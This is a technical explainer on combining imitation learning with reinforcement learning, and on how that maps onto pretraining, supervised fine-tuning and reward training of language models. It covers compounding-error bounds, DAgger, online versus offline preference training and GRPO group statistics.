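# Imitation Learning Followed by Reinforcement Learning, and Its Counterpart in Tuning Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models

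## The two stages, and what they correspond to in language models

Imitation learning followed by reinforcement learning trains a system to act in two stages. In the first, the system learns to copy recorded examples of someone doing a task. In the second, it attempts the task itself, receives a numerical reward for the result, and changes so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have trained game-playing programs and robot arms this way. Developers of large language models do something very similar when they train a network to predict human writing, train it again on examples of good replies, and then train it against a reward. Reward training starts from the policy learned by imitation, also known as the prior, instead of from random behaviour.

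### The vocabulary, on a small robot task

A robot arm with a gripper has ten seconds to lift a block off a table and put it in a tray. Ten times a second, a computer reads the *state* $s_t$ (the joint angles, the gripper's opening, and the block's position) and picks an *action* $a_t$, a small movement of the arm or fingers. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems, it is a neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$. A *trajectory* $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that someone else produced, for instance by steering the arm by remote control while the computer logged the states and actions.

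The *reward* $r_t$ is a number attached to each step. Here it could be 1 at the moment the block lands in the tray, which ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. The *return* adds up the rewards along the trajectory, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later ones: $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a block that lands at step 50 earns a return of about 0.61 and one that lands at step 90 about 0.40, so the discount favours speed. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training of language models, writes the probability of a whole trajectory as

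$$p_\pi(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\,\prod_{t<T} \big[\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\;\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big],$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $T$ is the number of steps, and the first factor in the square brackets describes how the world responds to an action. Training alters only the $\pi$ factors. How far a block slides when the gripper nudges it is a matter of physics, and no update to the policy changes that.

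*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the same parts for a language model. The state is the prompt $x$ plus the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$ (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). The action is the next token, $y_t$, and the transition deterministically appends it to the text. The trajectory is complete when the response $y$ ends with a special token. Every token earns zero reward except the last, where the finished response receives a score $R(x,y)$. Because there is no discounting, that score is also the return. A demonstration is text that somebody else wrote.

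Some researchers treat the whole response as one action, so an episode lasts a single step. *CPGD* (2025) describes both this version and the one in which each token is an action. The probability of a response is the same in both, because $\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. With tokens as actions, however, a designer can in principle reward one step of a solution and not the next, whereas a reward on the whole response applies to good and bad steps alike.

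### The copying stage

Behavioural cloning turns imitation into ordinary supervised learning. Given a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of state and action pairs $(s,a)$ from demonstrations, it minimises an average over those pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BC}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big].$$

Suppose the operator closed the gripper at some step. If the policy gave that action a probability of 0.5, the step adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds 0.11, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The formula includes nothing about the tray, so a policy lowers this loss by matching the operator, including any hesitations and fumbles. The demonstrator doesn't have to be a person. *LM-GRASP* (2026) uses the same loss to train a policy to reproduce job schedules from a local search algorithm.

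Putting the language model's state and action into the formula gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

apart from a choice between averaging over steps and summing over each response. This is the loss of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on chosen pairs of prompt and response. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) uses it under the name of behavioural cloning, as preparation for reinforcement learning. Pretraining, the long first run on web text and books, has the same sum with no prompt set apart: every token in a document is a target, given the tokens before it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) accordingly classes next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. Foster,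 Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, make the same identification from the other direction, starting from the theory of imitation and arriving at language modelling.

So a language model goes through imitation twice, and the two rounds differ mainly in their data. Lambert also lists some practical differences. In SFT, developers wrap each conversation in a chat template, a set of markers showing whose turn it is. They mask the prompt, so only the reply's tokens count towards the loss. They also use a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate peaked at $3\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining and was $1\times10^{-5}$ in SFT.

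### The reward stage

Reward training drops the demonstrator and maximises expected return. For the robot and for the language model respectively, the objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big].$$

The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ now supplies only prompts. The policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, generates the responses, so training is *on-policy*. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm for this, samples a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and moves the weights along $R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Cloning also moves them along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, but it takes $y$ from a demonstration and does not multiply the gradient by a reward.

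The two updates look so alike that *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SFT as a special case of reward training. In this formulation, a sampled response receives a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ if it matches the demonstration exactly and zero otherwise. If the policy would produce the demonstration one time in a hundred, the implied reward is 100. The algebra is right, but this "reward" does not measure success at anything, and it shrinks as the policy learns to reproduce the demonstration. In practice, developers also subtract a penalty from the actual RL reward when the policy drifts from a reference policy, usually the starting one.

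In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), $R$ comes from people's comparisons of text responses. Developers first fine-tune a model on demonstrations so that it answers prompts. They then show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and response $y$. The standard way to fit it uses the Bradley-Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $y_1$ scores 1 higher than $y_2$, the probability is 73%, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. In the last step, policy optimisation, the fine-tuned model generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning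 algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. *Preference tuning* is the wider term for any training on comparisons, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which updates the policy on the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that, for example, compares a final number with the known answer to a maths problem or runs a test suite on generated code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers chose this approach because every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous check, so they could avoid a learned reward model whose noise might swamp the training signal. A common procedure, used in group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and related algorithms, is to sample several answers to each prompt and subtract the group's average reward from each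 answer's reward. If two answers out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before any rescaling the algorithm applies.

The parts of this method existed before they were combined. Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a road vehicle from examples in 1988, and *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces behavioural cloning to a 1995 paper by Michael Bain and Claude Sammut. In Lambert's account of the later history, an early system called TAMER fitted a reward model to people's scores of an agent's actions, and in 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues fitted one to people's comparisons between clips of agents playing Atari games. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019, and it became famous through InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. The name RLVR dates only from autumn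 2024, when the Allen Institute for AI described its Tülu 3 models.

### Base models, SFT checkpoints and released instruct models

Reward training can start from several kinds of checkpoint (a saved copy of a network's weights). A *base model* has had only next-token pretraining. Asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" (Lambert's example), because questions on the web sometimes appear in lists. An *SFT checkpoint* is a base model that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference or reward training, and it replies that the capital is Paris. A *released instruct model* is what a developer publishes for general use. It also replies "Paris", so we can learn little about how it was trained from its behaviour on easy questions.

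An instruction-tuned model has often been through several stages of training since pretraining. Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, preference tuning on about a million pairs, and RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. A researcher who downloads the final model and starts "the RL stage" is therefore running a fourth stage after pretraining. For the Instruct version of Mellum 2, which went through SFT and then RLVR, a further run would be the third. DeepSeek's R1 alternated between SFT and RL, with a first round of SFT, large-scale RLVR, another round of SFT on roughly 800,000 filtered samples, and a final mixed round of reward training.

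Yet people also apply "instruct" to models with no reward training. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, contrasts the base version of the Olmo 3 model with "the instruct one" and links to a checkpoint whose name ends in "Think-SFT". "Instruction-tuned" is ambiguous in the same way, which affects how experiments are interpreted. If reward training adds less to an instruct model than to a base model, imitation may have left less to learn, or an earlier round of reward training may have already produced the gains. A comparison that uses only a base model and a released instruct model can't separate these explanations, but one that includes the SFT checkpoint might.

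The term "base model" is also used inconsistently. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for whatever checkpoint an RL run starts from, and *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) uses it for snapshots taken partway through pretraining. Even when the term is used strictly, the training data may not be purely human. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) prefers OpenAI's older davinci-002 as its main base model because newer ones, such as Llama or Mistral, may have been trained on text from other language models. A base model whose pretraining data includes chatbot transcripts has already been trained on some demonstrations of the assistant's job. Continuing pretraining from an instruct model, which *Intern-S1* (2025) tested as an alternative to starting from the base model, also blurs the distinction between the two.

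### Pass@k and KL divergence

Two quantities recur in comparisons of a policy before and after reward training, and a question with two outcomes, right or wrong, is enough to define both. Let a policy answer correctly with probability $p$. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a policy solves a question with probability $p = 0.2$ on each attempt, its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 89%. Averaging pass@1 over a set of questions can hide large differences between policies. A policy that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a policy with an even chance on every question. At $k=10$, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliable a policy is, while pass@k at large $k$ is closer to measuring which questions it can solve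 at all.

*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i} P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}.$$

If the starting policy $Q$ is right 20% of the time and the trained policy $P$ is right 90% of the time, the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is $0.9\log(0.9/0.2)+0.1\log(0.1/0.8)$, or about 1.15 with natural logarithms. The order matters, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 1.36. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If $Q$ assigned zero probability to the right answer, any $P$ that ever produced it would have an infinite divergence from $Q$.

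### How well the parts match

The table compares the robot task and a board game with the language pipeline. The best-known example for the game column is Go, where AlphaGo's developers trained its policy on human games before it played against itself.

| Part | Robot arm | Board game | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Joint angles, gripper, block position | Position on the board | Prompt plus tokens so far |
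| Action | Small movement or grip | Legal move | Next token |
| What changes the state | Physics | The rules and the opponent's reply | Appending the token |
| Trajectory | One attempt | One game | One response |
| Demonstrations | Attempts that a person steered | Records of experts' games | Web text in pretraining; prompt and response pairs in SFT |
| Policy after imitation | Copy of the operator | Predictor of experts' moves | Base model, then SFT checkpoint |
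| Reward | Block in the tray | Win or loss | Reward model's score (RLHF) or program's verdict (RLVR) |

The analogy is loosest in the row for demonstrations. An operator who steers the arm demonstrates the task the arm will later do, but hardly anyone who wrote a web page was demonstrating how an assistant should answer a user. A base model that answers a question about France with a question about Germany may be accurately copying its data, which shows many writers doing many other things. SFT removes much of this mismatch because its examples do show the assistant's task, although the demonstrator is now often another model. Lambert describes Tülu 3's SFT set as primarily synthetic, with text from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

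Text also has no physical dynamics. A block can slip and put a robot arm in a state that its actions were not meant to produce, whereas a language model's next state is its previous text plus one token. Developers can also return to any prompt and sample a thousand responses from exactly the same point, which is impossible with a physical arm. The difference narrows when a model runs code or searches the web during a task, because it doesn't control the results.

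Lambert contrasts standard reinforcement learning, which starts from a random policy, with RLHF, which starts from a pretrained model. That difference mostly disappears when policies for robots and games are first trained by imitation, but the rewards still differ. The rules of Go determine who won, and a program that checks a sum is nearly as reliable. In RLHF, the reward is an estimate from a model that developers fitted to a limited number of human choices, and a policy can find responses that this model scores too highly. Training for a higher score can then make the responses worse, which is called over-optimization.

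## What imitation provides and why rewards are added

A robot arm that starts with random movements will almost never put a block in a tray, so a reward that arrives only on success gives it almost nothing to learn from. Imitation avoids this random search. An operator can show the movement in ten seconds, whereas writing a reward function that produces good grasping is often hard. Foster and colleagues add that imitation tends to need less data than reinforcement learning and to train more stably. However, the robot makes errors in copying, and even a perfect copy would only do the task as well as the operator, who may not be very good at it.

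### How small errors compound

The cloning loss is an average over states that the operator reached. Once the clone is running, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose it closes the gripper slightly early and pushes the block a few centimetres. The operator never did this, so no demonstration contains a shut gripper next to a displaced block. The network outputs an action anyway, but training did not constrain that action. This makes another error more likely, which would take the arm even further from the demonstrated states. The training loss can be very low despite these errors because it never covered these states.

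Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Let the task last $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the clone's average probability of disagreeing with the operator in the states that the operator visits. Until its first disagreement the clone sees only such states, so the chance that it has disagreed by any given step is at most $T\epsilon$. Assume the worst, that after a disagreement the clone pays the full cost at every remaining step. The expected extra cost per step is then at most $T\epsilon$, and over $T$ steps

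$$C(\hat\pi) - C(\pi^*) \le T^2\epsilon,$$

where $C$ is expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ the clone and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a step-by-step version. If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, its first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and ruins the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is

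$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\epsilon\,(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}\;\le\;\min(T,\;T^2\epsilon).$$

For the 100-step block task with $\epsilon=0.001$, the sum is 4.9 steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises it to 18.8, nearly four times as much. A clone that recovered immediately from every slip would lose only 0.1 steps on the shorter task and 0.2 on the longer one. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the 100-step clone loses 37 steps, and the growth is already slowing because a clone can't lose more than $T$ steps.

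### Asking the expert again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Developers first train a policy by ordinary cloning, then run it, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert what they would have done in each one. They add these labelled states to the original data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. After several rounds, the data include displaced blocks and half-closed grippers, each with the expert's correction. The developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

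The guarantee replaces one factor of $T$ with a number $u$, the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards:

$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the states gathered over $N$ rounds, and $N$ has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. If the operator can repair any slip in three steps, then for a 100-step task with an error of 0.001, the main term is 0.3, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound. If the slip knocks the block onto the floor, no correction helps, so $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, with a human expert, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner as the expert. It outperformed earlier methods on both.

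The drawback is that an expert has to spend time labeling states that only a flawed policy would reach. For a language model, a writer would have to continue the model's own half-finished answers. Ross and colleagues also cite an example from sequence prediction that resembles how language models learn. A predictor trains with the correct previous output as its input but has to use its own outputs at test time, and for small $\epsilon$ its mistakes again grow like $T^2\epsilon$.

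### When cloning escapes the quadratic cost

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any learner can do with $N$ demonstrations, in the *tabular* setting, where there are $S$ distinct states and the learner treats each separately. A clone of a deterministic expert errs only in states missing from its data. Its average error is then of order $S/N$, and the quadratic bound turns this into a loss of order $ST^2/N$. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, restate the result for demonstrators who may act randomly:

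$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \;\lesssim\; \frac{S\,T^2\log N}{N},$$

where $J$ is expected total reward and $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors. Roughly speaking, a task twice as long takes four times as many demonstrations for the same loss.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for the hardest problems. It applies even to a learner that can query the expert, so DAgger has no advantage in the worst case. Knowing exactly how the world responds to each action does help, and for a deterministic expert it reduces $T^2$ to $T^{3/2}$ or better. They also found that cloning from a single demonstration makes no errors on Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example. The 2010 bound gives the worst result possible at a given error rate, which may be far worse than what cloning achieves with the data.

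Foster and colleagues showed that the usual logarithmic loss can avoid the quadratic cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their bound is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; 8R_{\max}\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose between. (They extend the idea to infinite classes.) The conditions are:

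- The expert's policy is in the class $\Pi$, so the network could represent it exactly.
- The expert is deterministic.
- Total reward stays within a fixed range.
- $\log|\Pi|$ does not grow with $T$, as when one network with the same weights acts at every step.

In the block task the total reward is at most 1, so under these conditions the bound doesn't depend on the task's length. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R_{\max}=T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If the learner also fits a separate policy for each step, $log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ too, and the bound is quadratic again. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound covers this last case, so the two results are consistent.

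The proof uses the probability that the clone departs from the expert at any point in an attempt, rather than the probability at each step. A departure lowers the attempt's total reward by at most $R_{\max}$, however early it happens. The probability of a departure is the same on the expert's attempts as on the clone's, because the two coincide until the first departure. Training the clone on the expert's states therefore also limits how often it departs in its own attempts. When Foster and colleagues lengthened the task in experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the clone's shortfall did not grow.

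The guarantee is weaker when the expert is stochastic. The loss then shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$ in general, and when every step can earn reward, learning a useful policy may again take on the order of $T^2$ demonstrations. If total reward has a fixed range, the guarantee still does not depend explicitly on length.

Language models fall in between. Human writers are not deterministic, but one network produces every token, and a response usually gets a single score. On this theory, length alone need not ruin a cloned language model if the network can represent its writers, which is a large assumption. In their own small text-generation experiments, Foster and colleagues got results that mostly agreed with the theory but were less tidy than in the control tasks. They also warn that cloning probably does have practical problems, and that one source could be a network's inability to represent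 the expert. Compounding error is therefore a good reason to add a second stage in some settings, but it seems to depend on too many conditions to be the main reason in language.

### What demonstrations leave out

All these bounds compare the clone with the demonstrator, and they hold even if the demonstrator performs poorly. If an operator drops one block in five, a perfect clone does too. More demonstrations bring the clone closer to that 80% success rate and then stop helping.

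A related problem arises when demonstrators differ in skill. In the tabular case, Wagenmaker and colleagues write the clone's probability for an action as the fraction of times the demonstrators took that action in that state. Suppose a skilled operator succeeds 90% of the time, a novice succeeds 50% of the time, and each supplies half the data. A clone that reproduces the two styles in proportion succeeds about 70% of the time. It could also do worse, because the joint angles may not be enough to tell which operator was in control. The clone might then approach the block like one operator and grip it like the other, a combination neither used. Text usually carries more clues about its author, so a language model can often continue in the style of the text it is given. It must still be able to imitate weak writers, because their text was in the data.

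A clone can sometimes do better than the operators it imitates. If operators choose the right action 70% of the time in some state and scatter their errors over several others, a clone that always takes its most probable action will always be right in that state. But if 70% of operators share a bad habit, the clone will always repeat it. A method that sees only demonstrations can't distinguish these cases. Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude more generally from the tabular bounds that, without information about reward, no method can be relied on to get a better policy from the data than cloning does.

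The loss also penalizes errors that matter and errors that don't in the same way. For example, a worked answer to a sum might include one token where either of two synonyms would do and another that is the final digit. One model gives the demonstrated synonym a probability of 0.5 and the correct digit 0.99. A second model gives the synonym 0.99 and the digit 0.5. Both have a total loss of about 0.70 on the two tokens, but the first gets the sum right 99% of the time and the second 50%.

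DAgger has the same defect when it counts disagreements. If a policy knocks the block off the table in the first second, the operator's advice for the remaining nine seconds is to hold still. That is easy to learn, so the policy agrees with the operator on most steps of an attempt that can no longer succeed.

A reward fixes this problem with imitation by scoring the outcome. It penalises a wrong digit but not a synonym, favours a skilled operator's habits over a novice's, and can favour behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

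### The puzzle of training on samples

Human comparisons between responses also supply this kind of information, but that doesn't explain why developers go on to use reinforcement learning, because DPO already fits the policy to the comparisons as an ordinary classification problem, without RLHF's reward model or sampled responses. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked what RLHF could gain from these extra steps. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that a reward model computed from a set of comparisons cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did. Sampling responses from the policy adds no human judgement either.

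They proved that under idealised conditions the detour gains nothing. Any policy can serve as a reward model if we define $r_\pi(x,y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Direct fitting finds the policy $\hat\pi$ for which this reward best explains the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. Now let the separate reward model come from exactly the same set of functions. The best fit must then be the same function, $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$. In its simplest form, the reinforcement learning stage maximises expected reward plus the policy's entropy (a measure of how spread out its responses are), and the solution is

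$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp \hat r(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp \hat r(x,y')}=\hat\pi(y\mid x).$$

Reinforcement learning produces the same policy that direct fitting already gives. If people prefer one of two possible responses 75% of the time, the fitted rewards differ by $\log 3\approx1.10$. Exponentiating this difference gives odds of three to one, so the trained policy chooses the preferred response 75% of the time, as does the policy from direct fitting.

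A second theorem extends this to RLHF and DPO with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as long as the policy class contains the relevant optimal policies. Both theorems assume perfect optimisation, but they hold for any number of comparisons and regardless of which responses the comparisons cover.

In practice, training on the policy's own samples, called online training, usually does better. Swamy and colleagues tested this on short summaries of forum posts, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint and trained on the same human comparisons. The reward model differed from the policy only in its final layer. Both arms used the same DPO loss and settings. In the online arm, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom ones became a new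 training pair. GPT-4o judged the results.

Online training beat offline training by about 10 to 12 percentage points of win rate, and the gap stayed about that size with less preference data. A round of online training also improved a finished offline DPO policy, with no new human data. This extra round raised the policy's score on the regularised likelihood objective, which doesn't involve GPT-4o. So offline training had not reached the best value of the objective that, in theory, both methods share.

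### Explanations that fell short

Samples from the current policy may be more useful to learn from. Swamy and colleagues object that this explanation gives no mechanism, because the labels on those samples come from a reward model trained only on the old data. Given that reward model, one could in principle compute the best policy without drawing any samples.

Another proposed explanation is that offline methods fail to keep the policy near its reference when the comparisons cover too few kinds of response. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they cite earlier work in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the gap, and both arms of their own experiments used the same regulariser.

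Online training might instead face an easier optimisation problem. Redundant samples can still help a search, just as extra filled-in squares make a sudoku easier even when the existing ones already determine the solution. To test this, they added prompts from the SFT data, which nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate.

They also considered whether reward models benefit more than policies do from diverse data. They built a narrow preference set from the SFT model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online training from the SFT checkpoint now only matched offline DPO, but a further online round on top of offline DPO still helped. They count that remaining gain as evidence against the diversity hypothesis. However, the experiment is more consistent than they suggest with the first proposal, that on-policy samples have a value of their own. The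 gap between online and offline training from the SFT checkpoint roughly disappeared when the offline data came from that same policy, and the later gain came with fresh samples from an updated policy. Both results would be expected if the proposal were true. The objection to it is mainly that it lacks a mechanism.

The last rival explanation, that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses, seems true but can't be the root cause. Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary reward models with ones that add up a policy's token log-probabilities, with and without DPO's reference term. The ordinary reward models were best at predicting held-out human choices and at picking the top summary from a batch of samples. But they were already better on familiar data, so something makes them easier to learn in the first place.

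### Checking and generating

The explanation that Swamy and colleagues favour is a *generation-verification gap*: for many tasks, a rule that recognises a good answer is simpler than a rule that produces one. A reward model scores a finished summary. A policy has to choose the third word, and to choose well it must account for every way the summary could continue. In the entropy-regularised setting above, the value of writing token $a$ after the text $s$ is

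$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ (s,a)}\exp r(x,y).$$

A policy's token probabilities are the softmax of its $Q$ values. Fitting a policy directly to comparisons therefore means learning $Q$, which can be a far more complicated function than the reward $r$ from which reinforcement learning derives it.

This alone doesn't get around the equivalence theorems, which allow the two models to represent the same functions. The hypothesis also needs the premise that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. There is a good deal of evidence for this, but no agreed explanation. If it holds, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule, and reinforcement learning searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas direct fitting has to search all policies with the same limited data. The benefit of the longer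 route is then statistical, because it makes better use of the preference information in the comparisons without adding any.

Summarisation seems to have such a gap. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of its samples nearly as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and larger ones were not noticeably better.

The hypothesis also says where online training should stop helping:

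- **Very short outputs.** With almost no future to plan for, generating is about as simple as checking. On two-word summaries, online training improved the offline policy by around one percentage point at most.
- **Rewards as complicated as the best policy.** Swamy and colleagues replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by its overlap with a particular human-written one. A perfect checker would need to store that reference text for every post, and anything that stores it could just print it. Online training gave no improvement here, although a second pass of offline training gave a slight one.
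- **Unlimited comparisons.** Enough data would determine the right policy everywhere, leaving a simpler checker nothing to add. Their data sets were evidently far too small to show this.

The first two results are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because it predicted them and several rival hypotheses did not. But they come from only two tests on one family of fairly small models, and both tests changed more than the intended variable. For instance, two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. GPT-4o also supplied both the preferences and the final judgements. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. They also predict, but did not test, a larger online advantage on tasks that need long-range planning.

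The puzzle arises only if the reward model was fitted to a fixed set of comparisons. Running a test suite on newly written code gives information that no earlier data set contained, and so does collecting fresh human comparisons of the policy's latest responses. When sampling brings in such information, reward training would have an advantage over fitting the old data even if checking were no simpler than generating.

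## Why reward training depends on what the starting policy already does

A test suite can score only the code that a policy writes, so the policy learns anything new about what works from its own attempts. At first, those attempts depend on what it learned by imitation. The formula behind reward training shows how strong this dependence is.

### The policy gradient

For one prompt $x$, expected reward is a sum over every possible response, $J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)$. The rewards don't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities have a gradient. Because $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

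$$\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so developers can estimate it from a few samples. For a robot arm, the physics factors in a trajectory's probability don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient, and the arm can learn without a formula for how blocks slide.

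Reward training makes each sampled response more likely in proportion to its reward. A response that the policy never samples is not directly reinforced, however good it would have been. Its probability can still change, because probabilities sum to one and because responses share weights, so learning one proof may make a similar proof more likely. But neither effect depends on how good the unsampled response is.

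Computing the average exactly would not solve this. If every response had its own adjustable score (a logit), the gradient for that score would be $\pi(y\mid x)\,(R(x,y)-J)$, where $J$ is the average reward. For a response with a probability of one in a million, the gradient would be a millionth of the difference between its reward and the average.

When the lowest reward is zero, this update never directly makes a bad response less likely. Developers therefore subtract a *baseline* $b(x)$, a typical reward for the prompt, so that responses that score above it become more likely and those that score below it become less likely. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, since $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla\log\pi]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla 1=0$, but it usually makes estimates from small samples vary less. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, $A$.

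Sampling is slow, so developers like to use each batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the samples. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$ and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, training on a batch stops increasing a well-rewarded token's probability once it has risen from 0.10 to 0.12, or from 0.0001 to 0.00012. At that pace, the rarer token needs about 47 batches to reach 50%, even if every batch contains it.

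GRPO's baseline is the group's average reward, and the standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of $G$ answers, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and every token in the answer shares it. If one answer in 16 is correct, it gets an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If eight are correct, the values are 1 and −1. GRPO therefore gives a rare success a large push. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the group contributes nothing.

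### How often a group teaches anything

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and only one of ten actions is right at each step. The reward is 1 if all 20 actions are right and 0 otherwise. A random policy succeeds with probability $10^{-20}$, so at a billion attempts per second, its first success would take about 3,000 years on average. An imitator that is right 90% of the time at each step succeeds with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%.

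Let $p$ be the chance of success on one attempt. A group of 16 is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, with probability

$$1-p^{16}-(1-p)^{16}.$$

Under a binary reward, only mixed groups produce a GRPO gradient.

| Chance of the right action at each step | Success over 20 steps | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | $10^{-20}$ | $1.6\times10^{-19}$ |
| 63% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
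| 80% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 90% | 12% | 87% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 27% |

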